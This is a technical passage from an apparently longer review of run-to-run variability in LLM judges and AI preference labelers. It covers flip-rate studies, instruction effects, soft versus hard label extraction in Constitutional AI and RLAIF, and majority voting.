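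Changes in opposite directions cancel out in the overall score. In Yorke's experiment, 105 prompts changed outcome between the first two unchanged runs, 56 in favour of the candidate and 49 in favour of the baseline, so the candidate's score moved only from 52.8 to 54.0 out of 100.

The size of the movement that remains is easy to estimate. If d is the disagreement rate and N the number of comparisons, and the changes on different comparisons are independent, the win rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of about

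√(d / 2N)

For Gemini on Arena-Hard, with d at 4.94% and N at 500, this is 0.7 percentage points. The formula slightly overstates the variation, because a move into or out of a tie shifts the win rate by half as much as a reversal. A candidate with a 60% win rate against the reference would not fall below 50% on a rerun.

Two candidates with nearly equal win rates can easily swap places between runs, however. With Gemini judging AlpacaEval, Llama 4 Maverick won 39.6% of its comparisons with the reference and Llama 3.3 70B won 39.3%. The formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.6 points for each win rate and about 0.8 points for the difference between them, so Maverick should lead in about 64% of runs. It led in six of the ten.

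A leaderboard can change even when very few verdicts do. Haiku had the steadiest verdicts of any judge in the experiment, yet its Arena-Hard top five differed in 36% to 56% of run pairs, depending on how ties are broken. The fifth- and sixth-place candidates had nearly equal scores, and tied in three of the ten runs, so a handful of changed verdicts decided which one made the top five. With Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the top three changed in 51% to 62% of run pairs. Yorke's candidate placed 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28 models in three runs with the same setup, because several neighbouring models scored within about two points of each other.

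Ayyagari also compared the judge's variation with the uncertainty from using a limited set of prompts. For each of the nine pairs of neighbours on the ten-model leaderboard, a bootstrap estimated whether the higher-ranked model would stay ahead. With Gemini as the judge on Arena-Hard, six pairs failed a 95% test, and the same six would have failed with a perfectly repeatable judge. With the prompts held fixed and only the judge's runs varying, three pairs failed. Across all the judges and both benchmarks, the judge's variation added at most one pair to those already in doubt because of the choice of prompts.

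This is about what the formula would predict. For a candidate that wins half its comparisons, about a tenth of the variance in its Arena-Hard win rate comes from Gemini's run-to-run changes and the rest from the choice of prompts. Adding prompts would therefore usually make a leaderboard more precise than rerunning the judge would. But if Gemini labelled the 5,000 Arena-Hard comparisons twice for training data, about 250 of the labels would differ.

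### The studies side by side

The table lists what each study counted at temperature zero. If each of Yagubyan's questions split between only two verdicts, the minority shares correspond to disagreement rates of about 4% to 6% for GPT-4o-mini and 10% to 12% for GPT-4.1-mini. The table omits Tamba's results because they are not preference verdicts.

| Study | Judge | Comparisons | Runs | Answer order | Quantity counted | Rate |
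|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ayyagari | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5,000 Arena-Hard; 8,050 AlpacaEval | 10 | Reference always first | Disagreement rate | 4.94%; 5.29% |
| Ayyagari | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5,000 Arena-Hard; 8,050 AlpacaEval | 10 | Reference always first | Disagreement rate | 0.13%; 0.24% |
| Ayyagari | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5,000 Arena-Hard; 8,050 AlpacaEval | 10 | Reference always first | Disagreement rate | 5.16%; 9.71% |
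| Ayyagari | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5,000 Arena-Hard | 10 | Reference always first | Disagreement rate | 3.57% |
| *Reliability without Validity* | 17 judges | 2,391 MT-Bench | 3 or 5 | Both orders, apparently rerun separately | Disagreement rate | 0.8% to 11.2%, mean 5.6% |
| *Reliability without Validity* | 17 judges | 350 JudgeBench | 3 or 5 | Both orders, apparently rerun separately | Disagreement rate | 2.1% to 16.0%, mean 8.7% |
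| Yorke | GPT-4.1 | About 500 Arena-Hard prompts, one pair of models | 3 | Both orders combined into one outcome | Disagreement rate of outcomes | 21.2% |
| Yagubyan | GPT-4o-mini | 29 closely matched pairs | 10 | Apparently shuffled between runs | Minority share | 2.8% |
| Yagubyan | GPT-4.1-mini | 29 closely matched pairs | 10 | Apparently shuffled between runs | Minority share | 7.9% |

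## Why do some comparisons and some judge setups flip far more than others?

The 21.2% rate that Yorke measured for GPT-4.1 is more than twice the highest disagreement rate in Ayyagari's study. But with different instructions, the same judge changed only 2.0% of its outcomes on the same prompts and responses. Within any one setup, outcomes changed about eight times as often for some prompts as for others. Yorke's experiment is the best available evidence on both differences because it held the responses and the judge fixed and repeated every setup.

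The October 2026 experiment used the 500 prompts in the hard split of Arena-Hard v2.0, 253 on coding and 247 on mathematics. Each prompt has two stored responses, one from GPT-4.1 mini (the candidate) and one from o3-mini (the baseline). The judge compared them at temperature zero, once for each order of the answers, and the prompt's score is the average of the two verdicts. On Yorke's scale, −2 means the baseline is significantly better and 2 means the candidate is significantly better. A positive score counts as a win for the candidate, a negative score as a win for the baseline, and zero as a tie.

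The eight instruction setups combine three choices: whether the criteria are Arena-Hard's own or a set that puts accuracy first, whether the judge reasons before giving its label, and whether the prompt begins with a note that the task is coding assistance. Yorke ran the default setup three times and the others twice, for a total of 17 runs and 17,000 calls. All but four calls returned a readable verdict. The setups' total scores stayed between 49.4 and 53.9 out of 100, but only 131 of the 496 prompts with complete results had the same outcome in every run.

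### Close comparisons change most

A prompt's margin is the absolute value of its score. Yorke took the margins from the third run of the default setup and counted verdict changes between the other two. Using one run for both purposes would have exaggerated the link between small margins and verdict changes, since a prompt whose score happened to drift to zero in that run would have looked both close and unstable.

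| Margin in the third run | Outcomes that changed between the other two | Label steps needed to change the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.4% | 1, in either direction |
| 0.5 | 33.8% | 1, towards the other response |
| 1 | 17.6% | 2 |
| 1.5 | 4.3% | 3 |
| 2 | 5.5% | 4 |

The last column follows from the scoring and explains part of the gradient. At a margin of 0.5, the judge has typically called a tie in one order and a slight preference in the other, so the outcome changes if the slight preference becomes a tie. At a margin of 1, the judge has usually preferred the same response slightly in both orders, so the outcome changes only if both calls become ties or one reverses. At a margin of 2, both calls gave the strongest label.

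On three prompts with close comparisons, both responses passed Yorke's checks, so the judge had no reason to prefer either for correctness. In the earlier runs from May, each response won under at least one setup, and on two of the three prompts every win was by half a point.

Large margins don't rule out a change. On one programming prompt, the candidate's code fails all three examples in the question and the baseline's code passes them all. The default judge gave the failing code a decisive win in May and reversed itself in August. (Those two runs used an unpinned model name, so an update could be responsible.)

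The way logits shift between runs helps explain why closeness matters so much. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran small open-weight models 50 times on each test prompt, with varying batch sizes, on three types of Nvidia GPU and one Huawei chip. The logits shifted by similar amounts whether a token was likely or unlikely, but the probabilities moved noticeably only for tokens with a probability between about 20% and 80%.

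With two candidate tokens, a small shift Δ in the gap between their logits changes the probability p of one of them by about

p(1 − p) × Δ

A shift of 0.125 moves a probability of 50% by about 3 percentage points, a probability of 90% by about 1 point, and a probability of 99% by about a tenth of a point. Under greedy decoding, the shift matters only if it changes which token is most likely.

Fu and colleagues found shifts of similar size in all their models, from 270 million to 12 billion parameters, and on all four chips. They infer that some models' outputs vary more because they contain more contested tokens or are longer, not because the models' arithmetic is noisier. If that holds for hosted judges, the forty-fold range in Ayyagari's disagreement rates mostly reflects how often each judge is close to a tie. This is a guess, because Fu and colleagues tested only models that fit on a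 single GPU.

A comparison can also be close for one judge and clear for another. In Yagubyan's runs at temperature 1, GPT-4o-mini had a higher average minority share than GPT-4.1-mini on coding questions (39% versus 22%), but a lower one on reasoning questions (11% versus 32%) and ethics questions (0% versus 27%). Each of these averages covers only two or three questions.

Yagubyan also reports that question category explains about 31% of the variation in these rates, which would make some subjects inherently harder to judge consistently. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because sorting 29 questions into ten groups at random would explain between 16% and 32% of the variation on average, depending on how closely the two judges' rates match. Yagubyan's comparison with separate scores is more useful. Questions whose two responses received nearly equal average scores often had high minority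 shares, as the margin explanation predicts.

### Most changes involve a tie

Rerunning the default setup changes 21.2% of its verdicts, and 19.2 points of that come from moves into or out of a tie. The setup returned a tie on 18.5% of prompts. If that share stays steady between runs, as many prompts enter a tie as leave one, so about 9.6% of all prompts go from a tie in one run to a win in the next. That is roughly half of the ties, so a single tie verdict is unreliable. By the same arithmetic, only about 14% of wins change on a rerun.

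Ties change easily here because a prompt counts as a tie only if its score is exactly zero, while a win can have any of four scores from 0.5 to 2. Any change in score therefore ends a tie, but a strong win can weaken considerably and still be a win. A reversal takes at least two label steps, from 0.5 on one side to 0.5 on the other.

### Reasoning before the verdict

The biggest difference between setups was whether the judge reasoned before giving its label.

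| Criteria | Output | Coding description | Tie rate | Outcomes changed on a rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (default) | Reasoning first | No | 18.5% | 21.2% |
| Arena-Hard | Reasoning first | Yes | 18.2% | 17.7% |
| Accuracy first | Reasoning first | No | 21.1% | 19.3% |
| Accuracy first | Reasoning first | Yes | 19.3% | 19.3% |
| Arena-Hard | Label only | No | 43.5% | 5.6% |
| Arena-Hard | Label only | Yes | 41.0% | 7.0% |
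| Accuracy first | Label only | No | 52.7% | 2.0% |
| Accuracy first | Label only | Yes | 50.6% | 3.4% |

Output length may explain the difference, since the earlier calculation of divergence per token predicts a large gap between a judge that writes only a label and one that reasons first. But comparing these setups doesn't isolate length, because the label-only setups also dropped some of the instructions and produced more than twice as many ties.

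The missing instructions are unlikely to be the main cause of the fall in flip rate. Under Arena-Hard's criteria, the label-only version leaves out several steps, including writing a reference answer and correcting the responses' mistakes. The accuracy-first label-only version leaves out only the request to analyse each response and a sentence about how to weigh helpfulness and safety. If the missing instructions were responsible, the flip rate should fall less in the accuracy-first setups. It falls more, from 19.3% to 2.0% without the coding description and from 19.3% to 3.4% with it.

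The accuracy-first setups also complicate the explanation that longer outputs cause more flips. The judge doesn't write a reference answer in these setups, so its output should be shorter than under the default instructions, yet its verdicts flipped between runs nearly as often. This could happen if both outputs are long enough that most pairs of runs diverge somewhere, so extra length makes little difference. Yorke published the raw outputs, so anyone could measure their lengths and find where each pair of runs first differs.

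Ties are a stronger rival explanation. Having more of them would not in itself make a judge steadier, because ties were the least repeatable outcomes in the default setup. But label-only ties are more repeatable. By the same arithmetic used for the default setup, about 94% of ties remain ties on a rerun with the label-only version of Arena-Hard's criteria, and about 98% do with accuracy-first criteria. Among the four label-only setups, those with more ties also changed fewer verdicts on a rerun.

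A judge with no room to reason may flip less often because it falls back on "tie" whenever neither response is clearly better. If it puts nearly all the probability on that label, rounding errors can't change the verdict. The remaining wins would then be the clear ones, so they would be steadier too.

Another possibility is that some label-only ties come from a preference for one position. A judge that slightly prefers whichever response comes first would give the candidate 1 in one order and −1 in the other on every run, which averages to zero. Feng and colleagues found on the Sage benchmark that telling judges to give verdicts without reasoning generally made them less logically consistent, including when the two responses swapped places. Yorke's scoring can turn contradictions of this kind into ties.

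Other studies give qualified support to the idea that length matters. In Li and colleagues' MT-Bench experiment, adding only a brief explanation before the verdict at least doubled the disagreement rate, and this changed the instructions less than Yorke's experiment did. Atil and colleagues found that longer outputs went with less stable answers, but this is weaker support because difficulty could explain part of the link. When their prompts included worked examples, longer outputs also went with lower accuracy, and lower accuracy with less stable answers.

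Most likely, reasoning before the verdict makes verdicts change more often between runs because it gives the runs more chances to diverge, and the label-only judge widens the gap by consistently returning ties. How much each contributes is unknown. An experiment could separate the two effects by keeping the instructions fixed, removing the tie option, and asking for rationales of several different lengths.

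### Why 21.2% is higher than other published rates

Yorke suggests several reasons why the default rate is so far above the 0.13% to 9.71% that Ayyagari measured at the same temperature.

One reason is the choice of models. Yorke picked a pair whose published comparison on Arena-Hard is close to even, at 48.6% for the candidate, to make movement across the line between winning and losing easier to see. Ayyagari's ten candidates differ widely in strength and face an older GPT-4 model, so more of their comparisons should be clear. An even overall score doesn't guarantee close calls on individual prompts, because each model could win half of them decisively, but Yorke still expects a pair with a wider gap in ability to be more stable.

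Each outcome also combines two calls. When *Reliability without Validity* tested GPT-4.1 one call at a time, the model's disagreement rates were 4.5% on MT-Bench and 10.9% on JudgeBench. If two such calls changed independently, at least one would change on about 9% of MT-Bench prompts and 21% of JudgeBench prompts. The JudgeBench figure is close to Yorke's rate, but the match is only suggestive. Some changes in one call leave the average on the same side of zero, while a five-label scale adds changes of strength that a three-way verdict doesn't record but that can move the average across zero.

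Scores of 0.5 in either direction appear in 39.0% of the verdict changes caused by new instructions, against a base rate of 29.5%. But counting these half-points as wins explains only part of the flipping, since the default rerun rate is still 19.3% when they count as ties.

Yorke thinks output format may matter most, since the label-only rates of 2.0% to 7.0% fall within Ayyagari's range. Format can't be the only reason, because Ayyagari's judges also wrote an explanation before their verdict. Those explanations may have been shorter, since Ayyagari describes typical rationales as a few hundred tokens long, while Yorke's default judge had to answer a difficult coding or mathematics question before it began comparing.

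The label-only setups used the same pair of models, the same two calls per outcome and the same half-point rule, but no more than 7.0% of their outcomes changed. None of those features is therefore enough to produce a rate near 20% without the reasoning. The studies also used different judge models on different services, and nobody has yet run Yorke's default setup with one of Ayyagari's judges.

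### Separating an instruction's effect from rerun variation

The 6.7-point effect of the accuracy-first criteria, calculated earlier, is what Yorke calls an excess. An excess is the rate at which verdicts change between two setups minus the average rate at which they change when each setup is rerun.

The default setup changed 21.2% of outcomes on a rerun, while the label-only version of Arena-Hard's criteria changed 5.6%. Over all pairings of a default run with a label-only run, 41.6% of outcomes differed. Subtracting the average of the two rerun rates, 13.4%, leaves an excess of 28.2 percentage points (95% interval 24.6 to 31.9). Most of the 41.6% came from prompts that became ties under the label-only setup (31.4% of all outcomes), while 6.2% stopped being ties and 4.0% reversed.

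Subtracting only the default setup's rerun rate would have given 20.5 points, and subtracting only the label-only setup's rate would have given 36.0. Subtracting the average of the two rates is better, as an example with one prompt shows. Suppose the default setup gives the candidate a win 70% of the time and a tie 30% of the time, and the new setup always gives a win. The two setups differ in 30% of run pairs, but the default differs from itself in 42%. Subtracting only the default's rate gives −12 points, a meaningless negative effect for the new instructions. Subtracting the average, 21%, gives 9 points.

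For one prompt, with independent runs, the expected excess works out as

½ Σₖ (pₖ − qₖ)²

where pₖ and qₖ are the chances that the two setups return outcome k. This is zero only if both setups give every outcome equally often. It also means that a setup which is merely more consistent shows an excess, and Yorke deliberately counts that as part of the effect.

Because the differences are squared, small shifts add very little to the excess. If new instructions moved every prompt from a 50% chance of a win and a 50% chance of a tie to 70% and 30%, the excess would be only 4 points. The 6.7 points for the accuracy-first criteria could come from about 7% of prompts switching outcome completely, or from every prompt's chances shifting by about 26 percentage points.

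The coding description had the smallest effect, changing 23.3% of outcomes, with an excess of 3.8 points. The excess was 2.2 points on the coding prompts, where the description is true, with an interval that included zero, and 5.5 points on the mathematics prompts, where it is false.

The method needs repeated runs of both setups, but Yorke ran Gemini 2.5 Flash only once when it replaced GPT-4.1 as the judge in May. The swap moved the total score by only 0.18 points but changed 38.3% of outcomes. Yorke could subtract only the share of outcomes that changed between GPT-4.1's May and August runs, which left 19.0 percentage points. That figure understates the swap's effect if Gemini is steadier than GPT-4.1 and overstates it if Gemini is less steady.

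*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) makes a similar comparison for a judge that assigns category labels. Two reruns at temperature zero agreed with the original outcome labels at kappa values of 0.95 and 0.91. Agreement fell to 0.68 when the prompt was reworded with the same meaning, and to 0.57 when neutral codes replaced the label names but the definitions stayed word for word the same. Variation between reruns explains little of either drop.

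Other studies of judge design lack this baseline. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten reasoning models as judges and found that more detailed prompts could make them 28.9 percentage points less lenient when judging whether answers were accurate. Yorke points out that they had no reruns to compare with. Rerun variation is unlikely to shift an overall rate that much, because changes in opposite directions mostly cancel. A count of individual verdicts that changed would be much harder to interpret without reruns.

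Even with repeats, the excess is accurate only if the runs are independent. Yorke's runs all took place on one day. If conditions on the service that day made reruns of the same setup unusually alike, the rerun rates would be too low and every excess too high.

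## How much of the variance reaches a stored label when the labeler applies a written principle?

How much of a labeler's run-to-run variation reaches the training data depends on whether the labeler writes a rationale first and whether the software saves a winner or a soft label, which is the probability that one response is better. A flip rate counts only changes in the winner.

### Four routes from a verdict to a label

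Suppose a labeler judges the warfarin comparison on the principle of choosing the less harmful response, and it can reason in two ways. In the painkiller rationale, the most likely harm is that the father, with no safe alternative, takes ibuprofen anyway. After writing this, the labeler gives Response A a probability of 0.9. In the emergency rationale, the worst harm is a missed brain bleed, and the labeler gives A 0.2. At a temperature of 1, it writes the painkiller rationale 60% of the time and the emergency rationale 40% of the time. If it answers with no rationale, it gives A 0.60, as in the original example.

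The table shows what happens to this comparison on each route. The last route has two versions because the software can either sample the rationale or generate it greedily.

| Route | Stored label | Difference between two labeling passes | What can still change the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled winner | A (62%) or B (38%) | Opposite winners 47% of the time | Sampling of rationale and verdict, and rounding |
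| Greedy winner | A | Usually none | Rounding |
| Probability with no rationale | 0.60 | About 0.03 for one rounding step | Rounding |
| Probability after a sampled rationale | 0.9 (60%) or 0.2 (40%) | 0.7 apart, 48% of the time | Sampling of rationale, and rounding |
| Probability after a greedy rationale | 0.9 | Usually none | Rounding |

The 62% chance of A is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2. If the software records A as 1 and B as 0, the variance of the sampled winner is 0.62 × 0.38, or 0.236. The choice of rationale contributes 0.6 × 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.2)², or 0.118, and the draw of the verdict contributes the other half. Reading the probability after a sampled rationale therefore removes the half that comes from drawing the verdict and leaves the half that comes from the choice of rationale.

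On an exact tie, a rounding shift of 0.125 in the logit gap would move a soft label only from 0.50 to 0.53, but it could decide the winner under greedy decoding.

After either rationale, A and B are more than 1.3 logits apart, too far for rounding to reverse their order. To do that, rounding would have to change which rationale the labeler writes. If a single token decides the rationale, a 60–40 split gives a lead of 0.4 logits, which is probably too large for rounding to reverse, but a 51–49 split gives a lead of only 0.04. Rounding could then swap the rationales and move the stored probability by 0.7, even without random sampling.

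A stored label affects training through its average as well as its variance. Let y be the stored label and p̂ the preference model's own probability that A is better, which it calculates from the difference between its scores for the two responses. The usual loss is

loss = −y log p̂ − (1 − y) log(1 − p̂)

and its slope with respect to the score difference is p̂ − y. Over many comparisons like this one, training pushes p̂ towards the average label. Sampled winners average 0.62 here, just as the sampled probabilities do, so they push the model to the same place with more noise along the way. Greedy winners are repeatable, but they push p̂ towards 1 on a comparison where the labeler would choose B 38% of the time if it sampled.

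### Label extraction in Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues' basic labeler was a pretrained model that answered a multiple-choice question without writing a rationale. They scaled the probabilities of "(A)" and "(B)" to add up to 1 and stored them as the target for the preference model. In the warfarin comparison, this drops the 1% probability of "Both" and stores 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B.

These soft labels gave much better results than hard labels, which record 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser. Bai and colleagues suspect the reason is calibration, meaning that a response the labeler gives a 60% chance of being better is better about 60% of the time. The labeler's probabilities were reasonably well calibrated on test comparisons that Bai and colleagues had written.

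Bai and colleagues also tried a labeler that reasoned first, using an assistant trained to be helpful because it wrote better rationales than the pretrained model. The rationale usually named the winner outright, so the final probability was close to 0 or 1. That probability measures how sure the labeler is after one particular rationale and does not account for the others it might have written. Bai and colleagues noted that they could not get real soft labels without sampling several rationales per comparison.

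They instead clamped the probabilities, moving any value outside a set range to the nearest end of it. A range of 20% to 80% improved the results slightly, and 40% to 60% improved them further. Without a clamp, the final assistant learned to give more extreme responses.

With the 40–60 clamp, the two possible labels for the warfarin comparison become 0.6 and 0.4. A change of rationale now moves the label by 0.2 instead of 0.7, so the variance falls to about a twelfth of its former value. But the label still switches sides in 48% of pairs of passes, as often as before. When nearly every probability starts close to 0 or 1, the clamped label in effect records only which response won, with a small weight. The label for this comparison averages 0.52, so the preference model learns that the responses are almost equally good.

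### A random principle for every comparison

Bai and colleagues drew a principle at random for each comparison, so rerunning their labeling pipeline does not repeat identical comparisons. On average, a second pass would draw the same principle for only one comparison in sixteen. The worked examples in the prompt also had independently drawn principles, so an exact repeat would require recording both sets of principles.

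A perfectly repeatable labeler could still store different labels in the two passes if each pass applied a different principle. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) quotes another principle from the same set, which tells the labeler not to choose responses that are toxic, racist or sexist, or that encourage illegal or violent behaviour. Neither warfarin response does any of this, so a labeler applying that principle might store 0.50 where it stored 0.60 before.

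If the software stores winners, the share of labels that differ between two passes of the pipeline is

(1/16) × d_same + (15/16) × d_new

where d_same is the disagreement rate when both passes use the same principle and d_new is the rate when they use different ones. With invented rates of 5% and 20%, the pipeline changes 19% of its labels. A researcher who reported that figure as the labeler's instability would be overstating it almost fourfold. Saving the principle with each label avoids the problem, because a rerun can then use the same one.

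Bai and colleagues found that a preference model trained on labels from all sixteen principles was more robust than one trained on labels from a single principle. Each comparison got only one label, so any averaging over principles happened across comparisons, inside the preference model.

### Answer order and repeated rationales in RLAIF

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) also stored probabilities, using Google's PaLM 2 Large as the labeler. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. They ended the prompt with words such as "Preferred Summary=" and converted the model's scores for the tokens "1" and "2" into a probability for each response.

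Their best-performing prompts used two of the routes above. For harmlessness, the labeler answered without a rationale. For summaries and helpful dialogue, it wrote a rationale under greedy decoding, and the software then read the probability.

The labeler scored every comparison twice, with the responses in opposite orders, and the software averaged the two results. If response A gets 0.75 when it comes first and 0.45 when it comes second, the stored label is 0.60. Averaging cancels a steady preference for one position. PaLM 2 Large picked the same position in both orders on 18% of summary comparisons, and the smallest PaLM 2 model did so on 56%.

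Averaging the two orders also reduces rerun variation, because each order has its own rationale. If rounding changes one rationale, the stored label moves half as far as it would with a single order.

The rationales for summaries were also short, averaging 61 tokens. At the 0.2% chance of divergence per token assumed earlier, two greedy passes would produce different text about one time in nine.

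Lee and colleagues tested whether averaging several sampled rationales produces better labels than using one greedy rationale. They sampled 16 rationales for each answer order, averaged the resulting probabilities, and measured how often the label matched the human preference on 3,000 to 4,000 summary comparisons. Labels from one greedy rationale matched 78.0% of the time. Labels averaged over 16 rationales matched 76.2% of the time at a temperature of 0.3, and agreement fell steadily as the temperature rose, reaching 72.8% at a temperature of 1.

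Random variation in the labels is unlikely to explain the loss. Averaging 16 rationales halves the random spread compared with averaging four, but the two gave results within 0.4 points of each other. Lee and colleagues suggest that sampling produces worse rationales than greedy decoding. In one of their examples, the rationale sampled at temperature 1 attributes a detail about the cats' diagnosis to the wrong summary.

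Bai and colleagues had reported the opposite, a small gain in accuracy from averaging five sampled rationales. The two findings may be compatible, because Lee and colleagues compared the average with a greedy rationale. If Bai and colleagues compared their average with a single sampled rationale, they used a weaker baseline.

Lee and colleagues also tried a version that stores no labels. The labeler scores each response from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, and the reward is the probability-weighted average of the ten scores. Any rounding error is then new at each call, whereas a stored label keeps its error throughout training.

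### Labeling practice in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers describe labelers with longer written rules, and some of these labelers store only a winner. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B judge responses to sensitive requests. The prompt listed sensitive topics and described each of eight rules in one sentence. At temperature zero, the model gave each response one of five verdicts, such as "justified refusal" or "harmful compliance", or called it ambiguous. A fixed ranking of the verdicts then decided which response won.

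Lyu and Rahmani used the winners for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate preference model. The judge labeled the data once, and they reused its stored verdicts in five training runs with different seeds. Their error bars therefore include variation from training but not from labeling.

One proposal is a labeler whose labels anyone can recompute. A language model fills in a form about the request and each response, recording, for example, whether the request asks for step-by-step instructions and whether the response is a refusal. Fixed rules then turn the form into verdicts. Recomputing from the stored forms reproduced all 465 labels without calling the model again.

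The rules always give the same label for the same form, but the model may fill in the form differently on another run, and a single changed entry can reverse the label. Suppose a student asks about a dangerous chemical for a history essay. If the form records no request for a method or for steps, the rules rank an informative answer above a refusal. If "asks for steps" changes to true, they rank the refusal higher.

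That entry was also the least reliable when Lyu and Rahmani checked the model against six human raters. The model got it wrong on 43 of 182 requests, each time by marking a request for steps where the raters saw none. The check measured errors, not changes between runs, but the model may also be close to undecided on a question it often gets wrong.

The two labelers used the same language model but preferred opposite responses on 93 of 443 pairs (21%). Measuring how much of this disagreement is ordinary run-to-run variation would require rerunning the judge.

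*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) gives less detail about its labelers, which were OpenAI's GPT-5 models run with minimal reasoning effort. The judge template it prints for measuring win rates allows only "0" or "1" as the winner, so the verdict includes no probability.

The labelers in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) followed the same written guideline as the project's human annotators and used up to eight worked examples. Some could search the web. If the search results change between two passes, the labeler reads different text, so the comparison is no longer identical.

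*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) notes that training methods usually treat pairwise labels as simple targets. It proposes flagging unstable examples before training so that people can inspect them or revise the principle.

### Do benchmark rates apply to principle-based labelers?

Published flip rates are irrelevant to a labeler that stores a direct probability, because they don't measure how far a probability moves. They are hard to apply to a labeler that stores a winner, because most come from judges using general quality criteria instead of a specific principle. The standard MT-Bench prompt, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reprints, lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as factors for the judge to consider. Yagubyan asked only which response was better.

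No published study appears to have rerun a pairwise labeler on a written principle and counted the changed labels. The nearest evidence is as follows:

- Yorke's accuracy-first criteria changed 19.3% of pairwise outcomes on a rerun, though accuracy is still a general standard of quality.
- In *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025), a judge that scored 57 clinical interactions twice for alignment with policy gave the same score 84% of the time.
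- In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), a judge that checked reasoning for false premises changed its yes-or-no answer on 16 of 200 items.
- Tamba's safety grader, which passes or fails single responses, split almost evenly on its worst borderline items.
- Bohacek and colleagues' sycophancy scores hardly varied at temperature zero.

These results are too different to combine, and some are imprecise. In one sample of 57 interactions, 16% of policy scores changed, but the true rate could be from about 9% to 27%.

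Rounding works the same way under any instruction, so a principle can change the flip rate only by changing how long the labeler reasons or how many comparisons are close. Harmlessness data may contain many close comparisons. Bai and colleagues sampled both responses in each pair from the same model, whereas Ayyagari's candidates differed widely in strength. Lee and colleagues had people rate the harmlessness of responses one at a time, because so many were equally safe that ranking them was difficult.

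Verdicts probably vary more from run to run when the principle is vague. He et al. point out that a model told to minimise harm might switch unpredictably between counting only physical harm and including emotional harm. In the warfarin comparison, the painkiller and emergency rationales likewise rest on different readings of the principle, and each leads to a different winner.

More precise wording may help. In a study by He and colleagues, rewriting ambiguous rules and, separately, telling models how to interpret them each made a panel of models agree more often on 5,000 scenarios taken from real conversations. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) reports that detailed definitions for each category, combined with panels of models, reduced disagreement between models up to 57-fold.

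Both studies measured agreement between different models, and a rule on which models agree could still produce near-ties within one of them. But the comparisons on which models disagree also seem likely to get different verdicts from a single model across runs, because a model can write more than one reasonable rationale when the rule doesn't settle the winner.

*Reliability without Validity* found that verdicts on MT-Bench changed between runs at a mean rate of 5.6%. That figure is more likely to be too low than too high for a labeler that reasons from a one-sentence harmlessness principle and stores the winner chosen by greedy decoding. A detailed rulebook could bring the rate below 5.6%.

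## Do repeated votes help, and is a repeatable verdict a better one?

A developer who stores winners can make the labels steadier by calling the labeler several times on each comparison and keeping the most common verdict. This makes the labels more accurate only where the verdict the labeler returns most often is correct.

### What a majority vote can settle

Suppose each call returns A with probability p, the calls are independent, ties are not allowed, and the number of votes, K, is odd. The vote returns A if more than half of the calls do:

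P(vote returns A) = Σₖ C(K, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴷ⁻ᵏ, for k from (K + 1)/2 to K

If a judge returns A with probability 0.7 on each independent run, a majority vote over three runs returns A 78% of the time. All three runs return A with probability 0.343, and exactly two do with probability 0.441.

| Chance of A on one call | 3 votes | 5 votes | 11 votes | Votes needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57% | 59% | 63% | about 270 |
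| 60% | 65% | 68% | 75% | about 65 |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 92% | about 15 |
| 80% | 90% | 94% | 99% | 7 |
| 90% | 97% | 99% | over 99.9% | 3 |

For close comparisons, the last column follows approximately from

K ≈ 2.7 × p(1 − p) / (p − ½)²

so halving the lead over 50% roughly quadruples the number of votes. The warfarin comparison, where A has about a 60% chance, would need some 65 calls.

Voting is worth doing when the judge picks the same response about 70% to 90% of the time. At 70%, two labeling passes that each store a single verdict disagree 42% of the time, while two that each store the majority of eleven votes disagree 14% of the time. At 55%, eleven votes only lower the disagreement rate from 50% to 46%, so a developer would do better to record the comparison as a tie or store the share of votes for A as a soft label. Even that share is rough, since eleven votes on the warfarin comparison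 would give a figure that is typically off by 15 percentage points.

Voting can't settle many of the comparisons on which real judges are unstable. The fairly even splits that Ayyagari observed are close to what a judge would produce if its chance of choosing A on unstable comparisons were spread evenly between 0 and 1. In that case, taking the majority of three votes lowers the disagreement rate by 23%, and the majority of five lowers it by 35%. Gemini's 4.9% on Arena-Hard would fall to about 3.8% with three votes or 3.2% with five, and halving it would take about ten votes per comparison.

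Three votes needn't cost three calls. If the first two verdicts match, the third can't change the result, so the software can stop. For a judge with a disagreement rate of 5.6%, the third call is necessary on only 5.6% of comparisons. (If the judge can also declare a tie, three votes can split 1–1–1, and the developer needs a rule for that case.)

### How many votes Yagubyan's judges needed

Yagubyan used the fifty verdicts recorded per question at a temperature of 1 to estimate how many votes are needed. For each number of votes K, a simulation drew K of the fifty verdicts at random 500 times, each time checking whether their majority matched the majority of all fifty.

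| Questions | Votes for 90% | Votes for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 3 | 11 |
| 14 easy questions (mean minority share under 10%) | 1 | 3 |
| 15 hard questions (10% or more) | 15 | more than 50 |

A single verdict matched the fifty-vote majority 86.6% of the time. The paper's abstract gives 15 votes for high-variance questions right after a 95% figure, but the detailed results show 15 votes reaching only 90% on those questions.

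The "more than 50" figure comes from a few near-ties. The hard questions have a mean minority share of 23.6%, and if they all had that share, nine votes would reach 95%. But GPT-4o-mini had four questions with shares of 44% or 46%. If the votes on these split between two verdicts, a fresh set of fifty would fail to reproduce the recorded majority about a quarter of the time, which is enough to keep the average for the fifteen questions below 95%. The fifty-vote majority is a poor reference on such questions because it could easily have gone the other way.

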